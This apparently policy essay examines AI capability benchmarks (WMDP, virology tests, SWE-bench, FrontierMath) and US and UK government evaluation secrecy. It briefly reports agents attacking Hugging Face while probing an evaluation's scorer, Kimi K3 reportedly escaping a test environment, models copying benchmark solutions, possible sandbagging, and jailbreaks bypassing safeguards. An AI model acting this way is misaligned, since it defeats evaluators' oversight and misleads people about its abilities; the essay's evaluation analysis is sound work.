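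WMDP is now roughly saturated. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that several newer models match or exceed experts on its biology questions. Contamination could explain some of the improvement, since the questions have been online since 2024, but probably not all of it, because models have improved so much at biology in general. WMDP's developers meant a low score to suggest that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but they did not mean a high score to show that it can help, since it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. Saturation is therefore a particular problem, because few leading models now score low enough for WMDP to offer that reassurance.

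### The Virology Capabilities Test: hidden items, public scores

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, is much closer to laboratory practice. Its original version had 322 questions, some with images, about what has gone wrong in difficult virology experiments. The makers restrict access to the questions but publish the method and the scores.

Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and none of the false ones. To get a human baseline, the test's makers gave virologists 15 to 30 minutes per question and let them use any resource except AI models and colleagues (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent and outscored 94 per cent of the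 virologists.

The scoring rule accounts for much of the experts' low score. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80 per cent of the time will get all seven statements in a question right only about 21 per cent of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Guessing on the same question would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent on WMDP. The strict rule leaves more room to tell good models apart, and anyone can understand this from the published method without reading a question.

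Newer models score well above the experts. A second version of the test, released in July 2026, has 279 questions, of which 107 need no image. The AI company Reflection ran those 107 on 13 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 per cent, and Reflection's own Beam scored 52 per cent. Experts scored 21.1 per cent on the same subset. Because the questions changed, these scores cannot be safely compared directly with o3's. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a related set of 100 questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their possible use in weapons, all 13 models scored between 48 and 61 per cent. A score of 31 per cent beats the median expert.

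Reflection did not need cleared staff to produce these results. Restricting the items this way keeps them out of training data and away from casual readers, while developers, academics and foreign scientists can still get them if the makers agree. The protection is weaker than classification, since a company that leaked the questions would violate an agreement or the makers' trust, but not the law on state secrets. But the test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a leak would do less harm. That omission makes the Virology Capabilities Test a stand-in, like WMDP, though it is harder and less public.

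### From right answers to a person with a plan

Governments care more about uplift, the help a model gives a person, than about the model's own test scores. AI companies also consider uplift when deciding whether a model has crossed their thresholds for biological risk. Researchers tried to measure uplift in two experiments, and the results at first seem to conflict.

Zhang and colleagues gave biology novices problems from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some novices could use several AI models and the others only the internet, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice's help. To protect the restricted sets, the researchers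 gave each benchmark a code name and kept the unpublished answers from the people collecting the data. A few participants found full questions from two of the public sets online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the two early.

Reflection set a harder task for twenty people without a science education. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus, half of them with Beam and half with a competing model, Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. One of the other two Kimi K3 users earned about 85 per cent of that group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped novices.

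The experiments measured different things, so both results may be right. A novice writing a plan has to know which questions to ask, which is harder than answering single questions well. But twenty people are too few to support a confident conclusion, especially one that favors a company about to release its model.

The information hazard also weakened the marking scheme in Reflection's trial. Experts listed 14 features that a workable plan should have, and left out several key ones so that the list would not become a guide for attackers. This was responsible, but it meant that users would have earned no points if Beam had been unusually helpful with one of the omitted features. A plan that lacked all of them, and so could not have worked, would have lost no points. A grader with a clearance could have avoided this problem by working from a complete list in a closed room.

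### Who can find the mistakes

Complete questions are an advantage only if they are good, and secrecy makes bad ones harder to find. Anyone who suspects a wrong answer in WMDP can look it up and write to its makers. An error in a classified answer key may go uncorrected for years because only a few people see it, and they may all have trained at the same laboratories. Classification also reduces the number of people who can write the test. The WMDP team included researchers at universities in India, Japan and Israel, many of whom would presumably have had difficulty getting an American clearance.

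The case for classification is strongest where a substitute test could not measure what matters, as in nuclear weapon design, and where experts agree that an item would teach something dangerous, as with the 122 questions. It is weaker for the rest of biology and chemistry, where governments and the public have so far learned a good deal from a restricted test at modest risk. Publishing scores in this field carries some risk, because a ranking of downloadable models by their knowledge of viruses could help a malicious person choose one. But that person could also just try several, and withholding the scores would deprive everyone else of the only public evidence of how quickly these models are improving.

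Governments could also copy what Li and colleagues did with their 122 questions. A cleared team could write a few hundred complete questions, run a dozen models on both these and a public stand-in, and publish only how closely the two sets of scores agree. Outside researchers could rely on the stand-in for a while if the scores agreed. If the scores later diverged, the team could tell the public that the stand-in no longer measured the danger, without releasing any questions. The team would have to repeat the exercise with each new generation of models, since a match found in 2024 is weak evidence of a match for models that answer nearly every public question correctly.

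## Coding, mathematics and chemistry benchmarks: keeping tests from the models they measure

Questions about repairing a web program or solving an equation won't help anyone build a weapon, but the makers of coding and mathematics tests may still need to keep them secret, because a model trained on the answers will score higher than its ability warrants. Hacking and weapons tests have the same problem, but harmless tests are easier to learn from because their makers can publish what went wrong.

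Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a model has memorised the answers to 30 of them. It solves 40 per cent of the other 70, its true rate, so its total score is 30 + 28 = 58 per cent. A second model that has seen none of the tasks and can solve half of them scores 50 per cent, so the weaker model ranks first. Evaluators could recover the 40 per cent figure by dropping the 30 leaked tasks, but they rarely know which tasks have leaked.

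In a test of a dangerous ability, a score of 58 instead of 40 would be a false alarm. Evaluators who have seen several false alarms may start to explain away high scores, including accurate ones. A developer that has the tasks can also make the score too low by training its model to fail or refuse those particular tasks while leaving most of the ability intact.

### SWE-bench Verified

For about a year and a half, AI companies widely used a test called SWE-bench Verified to show how well their models could program. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each problem describes a bug that the project's programmers once fixed, and a model passes if its fix satisfies test programs that it cannot see. But the original fixes are on the public web, where AI companies collect training data.

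OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained in February why the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI first noticed contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting with a particular name, which the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Unfair tasks like this are good at exposing memorisation, because a model that has never seen the answer should fail them.

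OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task over 15 turns, and used a further model to check that GPT-5 had not given the answers away. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced original repairs or the exact wording of some tasks. In one case Gemini did this when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised, so readers cannot correct the scores as they could in the 100-task example.

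The company also found that many problems were flawed. It picked 138 that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. A second team rechecked every flaw they reported. About 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent) had serious flaws. Most often, the test programs required a detail that the problem description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. A model that fixed the bug correctly but gave the function a different name would fail.

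OpenAI chose problems that its model had trouble with, so the 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole test. But the 82 flawed problems are 16 per cent of the 500, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score at most about 84 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent. Three experts had independently reviewed each problem in 2024, when OpenAI selected the 500 from a pool of 1,699 to screen out this kind of flaw.

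### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that other developers switch to a harder test, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the public tasks are broken.

This time AI did much of the searching. An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the test programs, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed all 286 and judged 249 to be broken. Neither review covered the tasks the filter had passed, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

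Some broken tasks are too easy because their test programs accept incomplete repairs. The engineers gave this as the main problem for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1 per cent. If the other broken tasks were all impossible to pass fairly, no model should have scored above about 77 per cent. The best score was 80.3 per cent, so either some of those tasks were merely hard or models passed them by guessing, remembering or copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' own change histories.

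OpenAI has an interest in which of these tests people trust, because its models compete on them, but anyone can check the public tasks. In a discussion of *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the web forum LessWrong, one person said they had audited the entire set and found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. That roughly matches OpenAI's figures, excluding tasks that are too easy. The same person reported the problem to the test's maintainers and got no reply, so making the tasks public did not ensure that the faults were fixed.

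### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is mostly private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the current total as 338 problems, of which 12 are public. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours.

On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42 per cent in total. An AI-assisted review found the errors, and by May it had flagged fatal ones in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI then planned a thorough human review before it published corrected scores. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing company's article based partly on Epoch AI's newsletter, adds that earlier human checks had suggested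 only about one problem in 20 needed correcting, which would mean those checks missed most of the errors.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that a reader noticed a formula that made no sense in the first example problem, and the problem's author confirmed the error and fixed it. Apparently nobody had reported it before. The reader could spot the error because the problem was public, but outsiders could not check the private problems. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of those.

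The evidence does not show that secrecy explains the 42 per cent. The SWE-bench tasks were public and also had many faults. Research mathematics is also unusually hard to check, and the two organisations counted errors differently. The comparison does show that expert authors and a private test do not guarantee quality. FrontierMath dates from November 2024, so some of the errors may have affected published scores for a year and a half.

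The corrections may have had a large effect on scores. Digital Applied reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 35 per cent on the hardest group of problems before the correction and 72.5 per cent after it. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in this group and removed another seven. Even if the model had failed all 19 before and then solved all 12 corrected problems, its score would have risen only to about 70 per cent, so chance or changed settings probably explain a little of the increase. The ranking of the models stayed much the same.

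### Two held-out tests with government backing

In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test it had developed with CAISSI, the US government's renamed testing centre. The government chose the subject. The test has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the questions have both harmless and harmful uses, whereas earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests.

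Scale keeps the questions private because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop. This means that they improve more at the test than at the subject. He did not give the risk of a foreign government learning from the questions as the reason.

The company did publish results for roughly 30 models, and readers can follow them without seeing the questions. The models generally answered about half of the dual-use questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered anyway. Scale's researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

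These figures come from Scale, which hopes to build more tests for the government. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them, but three experts had also reviewed every SWE-bench Verified problem. The best models got a third of the questions wrong, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that is due to a lack of knowledge and how much is due to bad answer keys.

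OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, a chemistry test whose 99 problems draw on 117 published papers and patents. OpenAI cannot rule out that its models had already seen those sources, according to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026). One of the models, GPT-6 Astra, earned 95.4 per cent of the credit for reconstructing molecules but only about half for choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties. Memorising the papers should have helped it more with the numbers, so memory probably explains little of its score. This is still an educated guess, and evaluators would not need to make it if the material had never been published.

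NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme tests models on "blind" data. According to the road map issued on 24 July (NIST, 2026), the platform began with three tests and results from one model, and might eventually hold hundreds of tests. Owners of unpublished data can contribute a dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST plans a public leaderboard that lists each model by name with its scores and their uncertainty.

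NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, which people can handle without a clearance. The first tasks involve analysing images, so they provide little evidence about dangerous abilities, and NIST cautions against expecting similar results on new data. But the platform's design shows that the government can hide test data from developers and publish the scores without classifying the data or the scores.

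A model that never saw a test in training may still be able to investigate it while taking it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the testing organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Security clearances do not prevent this. Whether or not a test is classified, evaluators have to keep the answers and the scoring program where the model cannot reach them.

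### Why holding a test out is usually enough

As with the bakery task in the closed room, people without clearances could read DualChem without affecting any model's score, as long as the text did not reach a developer or the open web. Requiring clearances would need a separate reason, such as evidence that the questions would help a foreign reader.

Classification offers some extra protection against contamination. To run a held-out test on a commercial model, evaluators often have to send the questions to the developer's computers and trust the company not to keep them for training. A classified test has to stay on approved computers, and the people who handle it risk prosecution if they leak it. But evaluators can also avoid sending out the questions without classifying them, by getting a copy of the model and running it on their own isolated machines.

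Classification can also last longer than this purpose requires. A held-out task only has to stay hidden while evaluators are using it, and tests quickly become less useful. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in these biology benchmarks are no longer informative, although some difficult ones still distinguish between models. If a retired task contains nothing dangerous, its makers can publish it so that outsiders can see what the old scores meant and look for mistakes. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* considers publishing problems once every leading model can solve them, but supposes that Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI rules this out.

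Some tests can be public from the start. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody was known to have proved as of August 2026. A model whose training data ended before then cannot have memorised a proof. Once somebody proves a conjecture, evaluators can leave it out when they compare newer models. The closest safe equivalent in hacking would be a test built on flaws that were published with their fixes after a model's training data ended, though evaluators would have to keep finding new flaws.

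### Mistakes in a test that few people can read

Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, but most of the faults in the coding and mathematics tests made models look less capable. Underestimating a model is the more dangerous error in a safety test. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to release.

If 60 of the 200 tasks in the invented hacking test rejected every correct solution, a model capable of solving 80 per cent of the tasks would pass only 112 of the remaining 140. That is below the threshold of 120, so the NSA would not designate it as a covered frontier model. The damage would be smaller if officials had set the threshold by running a model they already considered dangerous on the same faulty tasks, because the faults would have lowered that model's score too. The stable ranking after the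 FrontierMath correction suggests that errors often affect models about equally. But if officials chose 120 because they thought a dangerous model ought to solve 60 per cent of the tasks, the threshold would not account for the faults.

Developers are also less likely to complain when a classified danger test rejects correct answers. A company that loses points on a coding test for this reason has good reason to investigate. If a classified hacking test rejects its model's correct solutions, the company gets a lower danger score and perhaps an easier release. The company may also be unable to see the tasks its model was marked as failing.

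The evidence mostly suggests that people with clearances can find these errors too. For the main audits of SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, OpenAI used hired engineers and Epoch AI combined AI with human review, so neither depended on crowds of volunteers. A government agency could do the same in secret. Having five people review each of 200 tasks would mean 1,000 reviews, which is a lot of work for people with both a clearance and the right skills, but the NSA employs many of them. An AI model running on approved computers could do the first review.

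It is less certain that anyone would order such an audit, or repeat it if the first one found little. Early human checks of FrontierMath reportedly found few errors, and having three experts check each problem was not enough for SWE-bench Verified. Cleared outside assessors might help, because they would have less reason than the test's developers to assume it was sound.

Epoch AI also published how many problems it had corrected and removed, while keeping all but 12 of the benchmark's problems private. The NSA could do the same for its hacking benchmark and report how much the corrections changed the scores. Developers and members of Congress would then know that someone had checked the tasks, and a foreign intelligence service would learn very little from the count.

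## CAISI and UK AISI: secret tests with secret or published results

A secret test can have public results. CAISI and UK AISI both withhold the questions in some of their tests but have published scores for named models, including scores for hacking. In June 2026, however, news broke that American officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Three days later, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models without publicly explaining the danger.

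### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations. The agreements allow testing in classified environments and let experts from other agencies take part, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

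The public reports that CAISI issued in 2025 and early 2026 mainly covered Chinese models, with American ones as comparisons. CAISI could test the Chinese models without an agreement because anyone could download them, and President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to publish such evaluations. In autumn 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. When evaluators used a common jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. A company choosing a customer-service model could use those two figures without seeing the requests.

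A May 2026 report shows why independent results matter. DeepSeek's own figures put its new model, V4 Pro, about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on the public coding test SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79. They scored 44 and 60 per cent respectively on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite small programs in another programming language. Contamination of the public test may explain part of the wider gap on PortBench, although the two tests also require somewhat different skills.

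CAISI kept the PortBench programs private but described the task, gave the scores and stated how much text a model could process on each attempt. It had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek's model did well. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check that it had set up V4 Pro properly.

The report also combined the results into one scale, using a method psychologists developed for school exams. The method treats each model as a student and each task as a question, and the chance of success depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Every additional 200 points multiplies a model's odds of success by about three. V4 Pro got 800 points, give or take 28, and Opus 4.6 got 999. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about three times in four.

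### The June halt and what came after

The Wall Street Journal first reported the halt on 9 June, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to its unnamed sources, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI could keep testing models internally. White House officials had also made it take down its announcement of the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

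White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the newspaper that the whole government was working together on Trump's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. She neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Gizmodo asked the White House and CAISI for comment for its article *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* and got no immediate reply.

It isn't clear that officials stopped the reports because they considered them dangerous. The Journal reported that some people inside the administration thought Cairncross and his allies simply wanted more control over model testing. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser asking that CAISI's research be public "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA had a role in securing government systems, but argued that open findings help other researchers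 and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

CAISI was publishing again within six weeks. On 17 July it released its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on another Chinese model, and six days later it published a joint assessment with UK AISI. So the halt was either temporary or had exceptions, at least for Chinese models.

In November, though, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. Secrecy is one possible reason, but the centre also had no permanent director, had lost staff and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It still issues guidance. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions,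 according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the centre was seeking comments on a draft about measuring uplift. Such documents may help others test models well, but a hospital can't use them to find out which model is easiest to hijack.

Even while CAISI was publishing, it left some subjects out. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation found that the Chinese models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on the subject. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked whether CAISI would test for propaganda in future. The May report on V4 Pro had already left propaganda out, so the June instruction probably doesn't explain its absence from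 the GLM-5.2 report. An adversary seems unlikely to be able to exploit such findings, since China's government presumably knows its own propaganda.

### UK AISI's simulated network attack

UK AISI tests models' hacking ability in two ways. It uses narrow tasks, which each measure one skill and come in four levels of difficulty, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack without help. UK AISI explained these tests in July when it published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

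One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 in May.

The success rate doubled, but with only ten attempts per version, these figures alone don't establish that the newer version is better, though it may well be. If the two versions were equally good and their nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, the newer version would have got six or more of them about 18 per cent of the time. Readers can calculate this because UK AISI published the number of attempts.

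The average number of steps is often more informative. A model that usually gets stuck at step 30 is far more dangerous than one that gets stuck at step 3, although both fail to finish. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

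The two institutes also described the range's limits. Nobody defends the simulated network, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route to the end. Finishing the attack shows that a model can break into a small, poorly defended network once it has been given a way in. A reader who knew only that Kimi K3 had "completed a corporate network attack" might imagine something much worse. Describing these limits does not reveal the planted flaws or the correct sequence of steps.

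UK AISI has not always been so open about individual models. By January 2026 it had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. It had also reported on 22 unnamed models and said it had found ways around the safeguards of every one. CAICT, an institute linked to the Chinese government, has also anonymised most of its results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT tested 15 models from three Chinese companies and rated nine of them medium risk. Anonymous results show the public how common a problem is and spare the companies embarrassment, but they do not help customers choose a safer model.

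### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, like Mythos Preview, was available only to selected users. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

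According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. It objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify withdrawing a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new models (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

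More than 100 security experts and business leaders, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the order. In their letter, they called the Mythos models "not uniquely good" at finding flaws or turning them into working attacks, and many said they regularly used other models for security work, the Associated Press reported. The signatories argued that taking the best tools away from defenders without a good reason was dangerous when America's adversaries were advancing quickly.

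The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Readers can learn very little from that statement about what had been wrong.

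Once the models were back, it emerged that Amazon had described a technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them. According to The Decoder, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model compared, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

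To judge the June order, outsiders mainly needed to know how Fable 5 compared with other widely available models, not how the jailbreak worked. Officials could have announced, for example, that an undisclosed technique got Fable 5 to find flaws in five of eight test programs, and that three other widely available models found flaws in five, five and four (these figures are invented). Those results would have made the order look excessive. If the other models had found no flaws, most critics would probably have accepted it. It would also have helped to know how often the technique worked and what level of danger justified withdrawing a model.

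Publishing a comparison with other models would have added little risk, even if, as an official could argue, any statement about an unrepaired jailbreak encourages people to look for it. The order had already revealed that something was wrong with Fable 5, and Anthropic published its understanding of the problem the same day.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. Anthropic was the company under restriction, so it had an interest in reporting a favourable government finding, though its account may be accurate.

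Outsiders later got some independent evidence about the experts' letter from the GLM-5.2 report, because CAISI included American models for comparison. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden phrase, as in the bakery example.

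| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

On the capture-the-flag exercises, Mythos Preview was not even the best model. On ExploitBench it was well ahead. The letter therefore seems right about general hacking skill and more doubtful about turning flaws into attacks. (These scores are for an earlier model than the two that the government restricted, and CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards for the test.)

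### When a score helps a thief

Results can be sensitive even when nobody can reconstruct the test from them. A foreign intelligence service with the resources to break into one AI company would like to know which company has the best hacking model. If CAISI announced that an unreleased model had scored twice as high as any other, it would show that service which company to target. Detailed results can also reveal weak defences. Criminals can learn what to ask for from a report that a model refuses to write one kind of malicious program but not another.

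Companies might also stop sharing their models for testing if bad results became public. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and a company about to sell shares has a lot to lose from an alarming headline. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing weeks before the June order.

Most of these arguments weaken considerably once a company releases a model. Rivals, customers and criminals can then try it, and anyone can run a public test such as ExploitBench on it. The version without safeguards is still worth stealing, and a thief can judge its value from its score, but CAISI published such scores for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. CAISI either judged this risk acceptable or did not consider it.

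The Kimi K3 report carried a more immediate risk. It came out four days before the developer's deadline for letting anyone download the model. Criminals could learn from it that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, until then the best downloadable model for that purpose, and that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. As with the virology scores, a criminal could have learned this by testing the models, but a company planning to install K3 might not have thought to check. In August, according to Khanna, security researchers reported that K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, so the warning was useful.

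Secret results also leave the public dependent on developers' own figures. DeepSeek's figures made its model look about six months more advanced than CAISI's did. Officials who can choose which results to publish can also pick the ones that suit them. When CAISI released the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates". The evidence did support an American lead, but readers would have more reason to trust such reports if the government also had to publish the ones that embarrassed American companies. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that decisions of this kind "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

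Once a model is on sale, the case for publishing total scores, the number of tasks and the state of the safeguards is much stronger than the case for hiding them. Secrecy makes more sense for unreleased models, jailbreaks not yet blocked, and step-by-step records of successful attacks. Most of these reasons for secrecy expire, often within weeks, and the results could then become public.

### Forty tasks and a 50 per cent threshold

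A test score means little unless the number of tasks is also known. Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks, and officials give special handling to any model that solves at least half of them. A model tries each task once. In the long run it would solve 45 per cent of tasks like these, so it belongs below the threshold.

On average the model will solve 18 of the 40 tasks, but its score will typically vary by about three with luck and the choice of tasks (the standard deviation is √(40 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 3.1). About 32 per cent of the time, it will score 20 or more and get special handling by mistake.

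A test this small can also miss a dangerous model. A model with a true rate of 55 per cent is above the threshold but will score below it about 21 per cent of the time. If its developer could submit three nearly identical versions, each facing 40 fresh tasks, and release whichever scored lowest, at least one would score below the threshold about half the time (1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.51). Outsiders therefore need to know how many tries a developer gets.

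More tasks make both errors rarer. With 200 tasks, the 45 per cent model would cross the threshold about 9 per cent of the time, and with 400 only about 2.5 per cent. An official who announces that a model "exceeded the threshold" may therefore have strong evidence or hardly any, and outsiders cannot tell which without knowing the number of tasks. Knowing that the test had 40 tasks would not help an adversary.

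Published numbers also let readers check an evaluator's error estimates. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 39.3 per cent on the 285 exercises in CTF-Archive-Diamond, with a standard error of 2.9 points. The textbook formula gives the same standard error for 285 independent attempts.

CAISI's standard errors for ExploitBench are puzzlingly small, at about one point on a test of only 41 tasks. Each task has 16 milestones, and the errors are consistent with counting every milestone in three runs as an independent try (41 × 16 × 3 = 1,968 tries). If CAISI calculated them this way, they are too small, because a model that fails an early milestone will usually fail the later ones in the same task. The joint report with UK AISI, published six days later, gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent on the same test instead of 21.4. Different settings could explain that, but so could a margin of error wider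 than the one CAISI published. Mythos Preview's lead of more than 16 points over GPT-5.5 may well hold with a wider margin, but a lead of two or three points might not.

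## The review framework of August 2026: unclassified and unpublished

CAISI and UK AISI kept some of their questions secret but published scores. In August 2026 the White House withheld the review framework, which, as far as outsiders can tell, contains neither questions nor scores.

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August to finish the review framework. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that it "was complete by the deadline", but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official added that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

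Most government paperwork is also unclassified and unpublished, but that doesn't explain why the White House withheld this framework. By September the administration had still not argued publicly that releasing it would help adversaries, according to The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Anyone weighing the case for secrecy therefore has to construct most of it themselves.

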